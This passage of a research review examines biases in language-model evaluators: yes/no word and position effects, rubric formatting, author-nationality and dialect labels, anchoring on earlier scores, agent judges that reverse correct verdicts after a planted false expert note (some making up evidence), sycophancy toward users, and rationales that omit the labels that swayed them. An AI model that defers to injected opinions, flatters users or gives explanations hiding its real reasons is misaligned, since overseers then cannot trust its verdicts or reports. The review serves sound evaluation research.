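A harder objection is that the test partly measures reading comprehension. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because it included a reversed question. The question asked whether a response contained errors, and the scoring counted correct answers to opposite questions as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues avoid that mistake because they expect opposite answers. Still, a weak model may contradict itself because it handles negation badly, not because it favours one answer. The verdict is unreliable in both cases, but a developer could fix a comprehension problem by asking only the positive question, which would not remove a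 bias towards one answer.

### Verdict, word or position?

Suppose a judge answers no to both "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?" about the same text, with each question followed by "Answer yes or no." There are at least three possible reasons. The judge may tend to reject whatever the question proposes. It may favour the word "no". Or it may pick the last option printed, which here is "no".

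In a yes-or-no question, these three always favor the same answer, so asking the opposite question can't separate them. Listing the options as "no or yes" separates position from the other two. Separating the word from the verdict requires having the judge answer with something other than "yes" or "no", such as a letter, and swapping what the letters mean. The table shows how a judge with no view of the text would answer if only one of the three influenced it. Its answers are the same whether the question asks about "toxic" or "non-toxic".

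| What attracts the judge | "yes or no" | "no or yes" | "A for yes or B for no" | "A for no or B for yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last option printed | no | yes | B | B |
| The word "no" | no | no | either | either |
| The negative verdict | no | no | B | A |

A judge biased toward the letter B would also answer B in both of the last two columns. Printing B before A shows whether the letter or its position causes those answers.

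Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this crossed design to 20 moral dilemmas, mostly taken word for word from earlier research. The basic pair of questions asks whether the model approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it. The flip contrast is the share of yes answers to "approve" minus the share of no answers to "oppose". It is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always says no and +1 for one that always says yes. If d₁ is the contrast with "yes or no" and d₂ the contrast with "no or yes", then

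position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest contrast, −0.91, made up of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. These imply a contrast of −0.49 when "no" came first. When the answers were letters instead of words, the effect of the verdict was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. So this model seems biased toward the word "no" and toward the last option, with no sign of a preference for the negative verdict itself. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because fewer than half the planned sets of answers from this model were complete.

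### A bias that the flipped question missed

In the summer of 2026, Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials, using 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Every configuration showed at least one effect of word, position, letter or verdict. Twenty of the 23 still did after Huang applied a stricter statistical correction and excluded effects below 0.05.

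GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off would have passed an ordinary audit. Its flip contrast was −0.08, which could be zero, and its word effect was −0.03. But when the answers were letters, its verdict effect was +0.42 in favor of the affirmative (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest of any configuration. The effect also appeared with other labels, such as numbers and plus and minus signs. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, with verdict effects of +0.26 and +0.32 and flip contrasts of +0.07 and +0.12.

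This result is a little puzzling because a preference for the affirmative verdict should also produce extra yeses in the ordinary format, where Luna gave none. Either a bias towards the word "no" cancels the preference in that format, or the preference arises only when the model answers with labels.

A further experiment gives reason for caution about the +0.42. Huang replaced the single-word swap between "approve" and "oppose" with two fully rewritten questions about complementary actions. Luna's verdict effect with letters fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a word effect of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. The size of each bias depends on how the researcher writes the opposite question, so a near-zero result with one pair of questions doesn't show that a model will be consistent with another.

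More reasoning helped unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's contrast 0.70 closer to zero. As Luna's reasoning setting rose from none to high, its verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but its contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so the contrast alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang proposes removing the fixed answers. The model reads the dilemma and describes in its own words what it would do. A second model then records which course of action the first model chose, or that it made no clear choice. The second model's job is much easier because it doesn't have to judge the dilemma.

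Two transcribing models both recognised a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 free-text answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both classified, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer contained a clear decision. Across configurations, the transcribed decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the same models' numerical ratings of the actions. Those ratings came from 24 differently worded scales, so no single wording determined them.

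The results apply only partly to grading. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, and the question format mattered most when a model was close to undecided. When a model strongly favored one answer, its responses to the opposite questions were usually consistent. An evaluator checking a simple fact should therefore be less affected by wording than one deciding whether a borderline essay passes or an ambiguous post counts as harassment. Huang's effect sizes can't be applied directly to either task.

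Even among dilemmas, the effects were only partly predictable. Huang used the original set to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would respond to ten new dilemmas. The predicted average word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor.

The crossed design carries over easily, since it only requires rewriting the prompt. The free-text remedy probably suits pass-or-fail decisions better than marks. A comment such as "Mostly right, but thin on the second point" might mean a 3 or a 4, so the second model would do some of the grading when it converted the comment into a mark.

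### When the rubric looks different

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, models gave more negative judgments in a yes-or-no format than on a continuous scale. Format still matters with a numerical scale, because scores depend on how the prompt presents it.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score answers from 1 to 5. They kept the question and the answer fixed and changed the rest of the prompt. Some versions listed the rubric from 5 down to 1, others replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and another added a model answer marked as worth 5. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on a set of 2,780 answers.

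| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric from 5 down to 1 | 24 | 24 | 29 | 46 | 31 |
| Letter grades | 18 | 20 | 25 | 31 | 25 |
| Roman numerals | 17 | 20 | 29 | 33 | 22 |
| Model answer worth 5 | 46 | 39 | 38 | 36 | 35 |

The last row differs from the others because a model answer gives the judge new information. Adding one generally brought scores closer to human scores, so many of those changes were probably corrections. When the model answer had a lower mark, some judges gave scores closer to that mark, much as they might after seeing an earlier reviewer's score.

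The other changes add nothing that should affect a score, and they made judges neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Reversing the rubric raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584. Qwen3-8B's correlation rose from 0.509 to 0.522 on one set of answers, even though nearly half its scores changed, and fell from 0.504 to 0.489 on another set. A developer who checked only the correlation would see almost no difference, even though many individual students or chatbot answers would get a different mark.

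Li and colleagues set the judges to be as deterministic as possible but didn't rerun the original prompt, so some of these changes, possibly a considerable number, may be noise. In the current version of JudgeSense, Qwen3-8B gave the same rating on a five-point scale only 73% of the time when the prompt was identical. The tasks differ, so that rate of inconsistency can't simply be subtracted from the rate of change Li and colleagues found.

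Bellibatlu and colleagues designed that version to separate the effect of wording from noise. It has 880 items, and 25 judges saw each item under two differently worded instructions for the same decision. In one pair, the judges answer yes or no to whether a statement is "factually correct" under one wording and "accurate" under the other. The judges also saw each instruction a second time, unchanged. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeated runs minus the agreement between the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated its rating of a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time under the same wording and 79.2% under a different one, a difference of 20.6 points.

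Across judges with reasonably stable repeat runs, rewording led to a drop of 18.1 points on coherence, which the judges rated from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points on factual correctness, 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to resemble each other, only the drops on coherence and factual correctness were clearly above the 2 points they considered meaningful.

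Most of the gap between coherence and the other tasks came from the width of the scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most ratings that changed moved by a single point. The judgment behind a yes-or-no verdict isn't necessarily steadier, because a judge can go from a confident yes to a doubtful one without changing the recorded answer.

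Among three Qwen3 models, size did not predict how strongly wording affected the results on any task. Across all the judges with stable repeat runs, the effect on the coherence task ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3 8B. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgment. If some don't, part of the measured effect is a reasonable response to a different question.

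Rerunning one prompt and taking a majority vote reduces random noise but doesn't remove the effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that in Yagubyan's study of two judges, switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. An unchanged chatbot's score can therefore rise between evaluations because someone tidied up the rubric's wording.

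## Do names, labels and earlier opinions change the verdict?

A writer's name, an earlier reviewer's score or the user's own opinion of the work can help an evaluator reach the right verdict, but they are often irrelevant to the criteria.

### Labels that name the author

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tests whether source labels, which identify the author of a text, affect evaluators. Four models each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates, healthcare systems and the status of Taiwan. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner from China, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large from France. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements ten times, once without a label and once with each of nine labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The labels, most of which were false, attributed the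 statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

Each model rated its agreement with the statement from 0 to 1 and gave a brief reason. This differs from grading, since a reader can disagree with a statement and still think it well argued. Germani and Spitale report in their May 2025 preprint that, without labels, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. They conclude that the models are not divided by national ideology. But the models had written what they considered "the right position to hold", so the results may only show that they tend to endorse each other's moderate opinions. On Taiwan, the most divisive topic, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok 2's.

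The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Across all topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points compared with no label. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. The University of Zurich's account of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (UZH News), reports a reduction of up to 75% for DeepSeek on topics like Taiwan.

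Agreement with single statements sometimes changed even more. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the label was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its agreement with a pro-Ukrainian statement fell from 95% to 15%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites the fall from 95% to 15% when it summarises the experiment, but that figure comes from one statement, and the average effect was much smaller.

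DeepSeek's explanations mentioned the label. It rejected the Taiwan statement on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Germani and Spitale therefore suggest that the models infer what someone from that country would believe and rate the statement against that view. They call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias, but the same inference can affect ratings for other nationalities. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the label changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA". The Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it raised DeepSeek's agreement on Gaza by 1.2 points.

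If this explanation is right, the bias falls mainly on people who disagree with their own government. DeepSeek's agreement with a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% when the supposed author was Chinese. A direct test would be to attribute statements that match Beijing's position to a Chinese author, which should raise agreement. The researchers also think developers may have trained the models, deliberately or not, to echo official positions on sensitive subjects.

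Labels that named an AI had much weaker effects. UZH News reports that the models trusted humans more than other AIs, but the label "an LLM" lowered agreement by only 0.3 to 0.9 points in three models and raised it by 0.6 in o3-mini. The same three models also gave slightly lower ratings to text labelled "a person" than to unlabelled text. Telling a model that it had written the statement itself lowered agreement in every model except o3-mini. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own. Those judges were scoring selections rather than stating agreement, so a label's effect may depend on the task as well as the model.

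### Dialect and accent

A text can reveal its writer's background without any label. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University studied how language models judge people by their dialect. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they adapted the matched-guise technique, a 1960s method in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker saying the same phrase in different accents.

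Abdullah and Orji replaced the recordings with 260 groups of written sentences. Each group expressed one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether the bias changes as the relationship gets closer. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with favourable words, such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", and unfavourable ones, such as "shady" and "corrupt". This produced more than half a million scores.

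Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed Abdullah about the choice to study housing. Housing is covered by strong anti-discrimination laws and has a well-documented history of people being judged by their speech. In telephone experiments in the United States from the late 1990s, landlords offered fewer viewings and less information to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income or credit.

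The study found that the models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah calls this bias covert because the prompts never mentioned race. The bias is in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its output would miss it. Those probabilities also don't show how often a model would turn down a tenant over dialect. A shift in the probability of "reliable" may be too small to change a yes-or-no decision, or it may decide a close case.

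Earlier research compared only Standard American English with African American Vernacular English. These differ in both racial association and prestige, so either could explain a gap in ratings. The two Nigerian varieties help separate these explanations. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin both suggest a Nigerian writer, but the standard variety has more prestige. If a model rates Pidgin writers lower, race alone can't explain the gap. Comparing Standard American English with Nigerian Standard English changes the racial association while keeping prestige roughly similar, but this comparison is less clean because the writer's apparent nationality changes too.

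Abdullah and Orji argue that any difference must come from dialect, because all four versions have the same meaning. But models also see dialect spellings and grammar less often, so they may be reacting to unfamiliar text. Research on German provides some evidence against this explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested both naming a dialect and using it, with one task on the traits that models associate with the speaker and another on decisions. JGU Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* reports that the bias persisted when dialect was compared with Standard German containing artificial errors. It was especially strong when the prompt explicitly described the person as writing in dialect. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family.

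Dialect also affects models built to score text. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gave reward models pairs of texts in what it calls African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models often scored the African American Language version lower, and they matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language texts. This drop in accuracy is closer to a grading error than a word association is, because it is measured against human preferences.

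Evaluators that listen to speech can penalise an accent in the same way. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models gave lower scores to Chinese and Nigerian speakers than to American and British ones, even though all the speakers read the same script. Pronunciation might be a fair criterion in a language test, but it is harder to defend in a job interview where every candidate gives the same answer.

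### Earlier scores

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests whether earlier scores affect AI judges similarly. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, which were competent summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and factual answers. The prompt had three versions: no background, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 3.99, so it always implied that the previous attempt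 had failed. The table compares results from the third version with those from the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
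| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell in every model, though the true drop for Llama 3.1 8B could be zero. The two increases in pass rate could also be due to chance. The models scored each text 100 times at each of four randomness settings, which removes most of the noise between runs. But there were only 20 texts, so the averages could change on a different set. Claude's true average change could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to −1.14. The effect was weakest on code reviews, averaging −0.05, compared with about −0.3 on the other three kinds of text.

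The study doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt that included it also added an attempt number. The evidence from GPT-4.1 is mixed. It gave one creative text an average score of 5.00 with no background, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so the judge seems to have reacted more to the earlier failure than to the number. On one summary, by contrast, its score rose by about 0.27 for each point in the earlier score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

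A second experiment used 441 messages from a commercial compliance system. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly on its own, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the older model's wrong label. For the other 219, which the older model had classified correctly, the researchers added a randomly chosen wrong label to the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

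### Opinions that the judge can check

Checking the facts could make a judge less likely to be swayed by an earlier opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agent judges, which are language models that can run code, query databases and open files before deciding whether another AI agent completed its task. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) assessed work on five sets of tasks whose results software could verify.

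Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the test with an added sentence that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had said that the agent succeeded, they added that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that some unspecified requirements were unmet. This false note affected every judge on every set of tasks, reversing up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

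In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and scored the work 0.99. When its prompt included the note, it again confirmed all 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work with a score of 0.70.

Brown and colleagues had three models classify the harmful reversals. In 67% of Sonnet's reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, but then changed its verdict to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifiers, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

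The note's wording mattered too. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6 only, the judge marked which kinds of error appeared in a failed piece of work. It marked far more kinds when a note asserted that a particular kind of error was present than when a note asked it to check for one. So "The agent misread the result" has a stronger effect than "Check whether the agent misread the result". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. The effect grew as the wording became more confident, from "might" to "definitely", and was larger when the opinion came from a domain expert than from an earlier AI judge. The test had no answer key for kinds of error, so some of the extra ones may have been real.

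On four of the five sets of tasks, agent judges reversed more correct verdicts after reading notes that the work had failed than after reading notes that it had succeeded. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where the agents had often already produced passing tests. On the other four sets, an agent judge that receives mistaken reviews is more likely to reject good work than to approve bad work.

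The two Claude judges made harmful reversals more often when they took more steps to investigate, but the correlations were weak (0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). Difficult cases may cause both longer investigations and less stable verdicts. For the open-weight judges, the correlation was negative.

### The user's own opinion

The person asking for feedback may also reveal what they think of the work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found early evidence that this affects the answer. AI assistants gave kinder feedback on a text when the user said they liked it and harsher feedback when the user said they disliked it. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

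The experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that current agent judges have the same problem. Their note had about as much influence in a final user message as in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, and about half as much in the middle of the record of the agent's work. Even a remark by someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, and merely thought that the agent might have failed, reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Many users give an AI judge that sort of opinion without meaning to influence it.

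A similar problem appears in medical advice. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated conversations with patients who held mistaken beliefs about their health. The models' errors tended to match those beliefs. Weaker models got much worse, and even advanced ones remained vulnerable. The models did much better when the patient had no such belief, so tests that ask a single neutral question would miss the problem. Although the study tested consultations rather than grading, both require the model to separate what the user knows from what the user has concluded.

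Some of what a user says should change the feedback. "I meant this as a parody" explains the purpose of a text, and a good marker would take it into account. "I worked hard on this" may justify a gentler tone, but not a higher mark. If a remark like that changes the mark or leads the marker to leave out a serious fault, the user's stance has biased the verdict.

### When extra information is evidence

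An earlier opinion can be evidence, especially when the reviewer saw something that the judge missed. In the database example, the judge had already counted the rows, so the expert's opinion added nothing on that point. It might still have been a reason to check whether the work missed some other requirement. If the judge finds no missed requirement, a vague claim of failure is a poor reason to reject the work.

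Opinions that contradict the judge can also correct it. When Sonnet 4.6 had reached a wrong verdict in the tests by Brown and colleagues, the contradicting note was true, and it corrected the verdict 30% of the time. When Sonnet had been right, the note was false and reversed the verdict 18% of the time. Suppose a real reviewer contradicts the judge and is right in a share r of those disagreements. The average change in the judge's accuracy on these cases is then

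0.30r − 0.18(1 − r).

This is positive when r is above 0.375. If these rates held outside the experiment, a reviewer who was right in only two of every five disagreements would slightly improve the judge's accuracy. But only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, so the improvement doesn't mean the judge is using the reviews well.

The older model had classified 49.7% of the compliance messages correctly. The published results imply that GPT-4.1, working alone, was right on about 48.8%, so the older labels were roughly as reliable as its own judgment, and giving them some weight would have been reasonable. But the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only the wrong labels, so it measured the harm done by a wrong label, not whether the full set of labels would help or hurt overall. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* notes that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate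 when individual ratings are noisy.

Even when an earlier opinion helps a judge, treating the two verdicts as independent makes the first look better supported than it is. Suppose two reviewers each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the second reviewer copies the first, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. If the second is anchored by the first but doesn't always copy it, the figure falls somewhere between 80% and 94%.

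Whether information about the author should affect the verdict depends on what is being judged. If a text says "I treated patients at this hospital", knowing whether the author is a doctor there helps to check the claim. Knowing the author's nationality doesn't help to judge whether an argument about Taiwan is sound. UZH News suggests running the prompt with and without the label, which shows whether the label changed the verdict, but someone still has to decide whether it should have.

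Statistical relevance isn't always enough to justify using a feature. Even if a dialect were correlated with late rent payments, rejecting applicants for speaking it would punish reliable tenants for how other people behave, and could break anti-discrimination law. A landlord can check each applicant's own payment record instead.

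## Do the evaluator's explanations reveal what moved it?

When DeepSeek rejected the statement supporting Taiwan's independence, it cited the author's supposed nationality in its explanation, so a reader could see what had gone wrong. Many explanations leave out such influences, even when everything in them is true.

### Why a true reason can miss the cause

Most texts have both strengths and weaknesses, so an evaluator can usually find true observations to support either verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example from loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both explanations discussed the applicant's debt relative to income, but one treated it as insurmountable and the other as outweighed by good credit. Neither cited religion. Over 2,500 applications,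 the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the religious detail changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited it.

A language model's explanation of its verdict isn't guaranteed to name the cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model generates the explanation in the same way as the verdict, with no access to how it reached that verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can't have produced it, and even when the explanation comes first, a misleading label can affect both. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it seems, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model decided.

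### Labels missing from the rationales

Researchers can test whether an evaluator's explanation is faithful by adding a label to a text, seeing whether the verdict changes, and then checking whether the explanation mentions the label. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, reports this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test material was 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The models chose the better text in each pair and briefly explained why.

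Below the two texts, the prompt gave each one a label, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." The researchers then swapped the labels but kept the texts in the same order. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label.

| Favoured label and alternative | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
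|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human, not unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human, not language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model, not unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The largest shift came from dates. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when the label dated it to 2025, and in 42 when the label dated it to 1950. Calling the author an expert instead of an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 18 points. The preference for language models over unknown sources appeared in all four tests, but it is uncertain because a net shift of 5 points or less can't be statistically significant with only 100 pairs.

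None of the rationales mentioned a label; they discussed clarity, fluency and completeness. This may partly reflect the prompt, which asked why the chosen response was better and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. A recent date doesn't make an answer clearer, so a judge following the prompt would not mention it. A fairer test would also ask whether anything besides the texts had affected the choice. Still, many evaluators use similar prompts, and people who read their rationales would not learn that a label had mattered.

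*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested six judges and more kinds of label. When judging factual answers, two of the judges often mentioned the labels. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. When judging stories, they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their rationales, and swapping the dates shifted their choices by 31 and 29 points.

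The same two judges mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their rationales for factual answers, but the net shifts were only 0 and 3 points. Opposite changes may have cancelled out, but neither judge showed a clear preference. Whether a judge mentions a label therefore doesn't show whether the label influenced it. Judges also sometimes state a bad reason openly. Ye and colleagues found that they praised answers for containing citations, even fake ones.

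Measured disclosure rates also depend on how researchers count. Arcuschin and colleagues look only at cases where the decision changed. They count a factor as disclosed if the model gives it as a reason or explicitly dismisses it, but not if the model only repeats it from the application. In their hiring test, QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates with better Spanish, and it cited Spanish in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The other six models cited Spanish too often for it to count as hidden. Whether Spanish should matter depends on the job, but someone reading those six models' explanations could at least question its use.

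### Collecting evidence before the verdict

In May 2026, Tapwal and colleagues examined whether labels change a judge's rationale as well as its verdict. They had five small open models each compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

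The prompt had five versions. Blind had no labels. Truth attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older summarising method, and Flip swapped these labels. Placebo used credible-looking badges with no relevant information. Reveal-After showed the swapped labels, then corrected them and let the judge revise its verdict.

The researchers measured outcome anchoring, which is how much of the change from Blind favours the summary with the favoured label. Let f be the increase in the share of verdicts for that summary, o the increase for the other summary and t the increase in ties, counting any decrease as zero. Then

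outcome anchoring = f / (f + o + t).

Even a tiny shift can score 1 if it is entirely towards the favoured summary, so the researchers also report f itself. The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, under an ordinary prompt and under Proof-Before-Preference, the remedy the researchers propose.

| Labels | Ordinary: first | Ordinary: second | Ordinary: tie | Proof first: first | Proof first: second | Proof first: tie |
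|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 | 460 | 0 | 34 | 29 | 937 |
| Truth | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 36 | 925 |
| Flip | 800 | 200 | 0 | 39 | 38 | 923 |
| Placebo | 960 | 40 | 0 | 39 | 33 | 928 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the Truth labels moved 46% of Gemma's verdicts to the first summary, for an anchoring score of 1. A judge that preferred the language model label should have switched to the second summary under Flip, but Gemma still chose the first in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, and two other judges chose it in all of them. Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but these judges may not have been responding to the labels' content.

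Rationale anchoring is harder to measure. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues checked whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label. This was true of about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, and at most about 10% of the other three judges'. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures are hard to accept as reported, since two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5.

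Proof-Before-Preference makes the judge collect evidence before it can state a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to a passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
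3. The scores are combined, normally with equal weights, to produce the verdict. The judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Under this protocol, labels moved at most 1% of any judge's verdicts towards either summary. When the researchers made one summary sound more assertive, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards it under the ordinary prompt, but at most 2% did under the protocol, and the share of explanations that echoed the confident tone fell from 48–67% to 18–26%. Asking the judges to reason through the same four criteria without fixing the notes first didn't give this protection.

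The protocol mostly produced ties, which was the right answer for most of these pairs, but the experiment doesn't show whether it can still identify a clearly better summary. The judges also saw the labels while writing their notes, so a label could still affect which passages they quoted. The results have no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

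Explanations do carry some information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's details. A second model saw the first model's answer and predicted what it would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If a is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and b the accuracy with it, then

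gain = (b − a) / (1 − a).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 30% of the errors, so its gain is 0.30. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

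However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. The principle sounds neutral, so someone who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt it.

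These results are compatible with the labels' absence from the explanations. Mayne and colleagues varied the details of each case, many of which were relevant to the decision, whereas the label experiments added irrelevant information. An explanation can convey a model's main criteria and still omit irrelevant information that affected the decision.

### Does agreement with experts show shared criteria?

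Loru, Nudo and colleagues tested whether evaluators that match experts' verdicts also apply the experts' criteria in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (PNAS, 2025). Six models read the text of 2,286 news website homepages, classified each site as reliable or unreliable, and gave keywords to explain their decisions. The researchers compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sites against explicit standards.

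The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly classified 35% of these as unreliable. The models' keywords for reliable sites included terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, much as a human expert's might.

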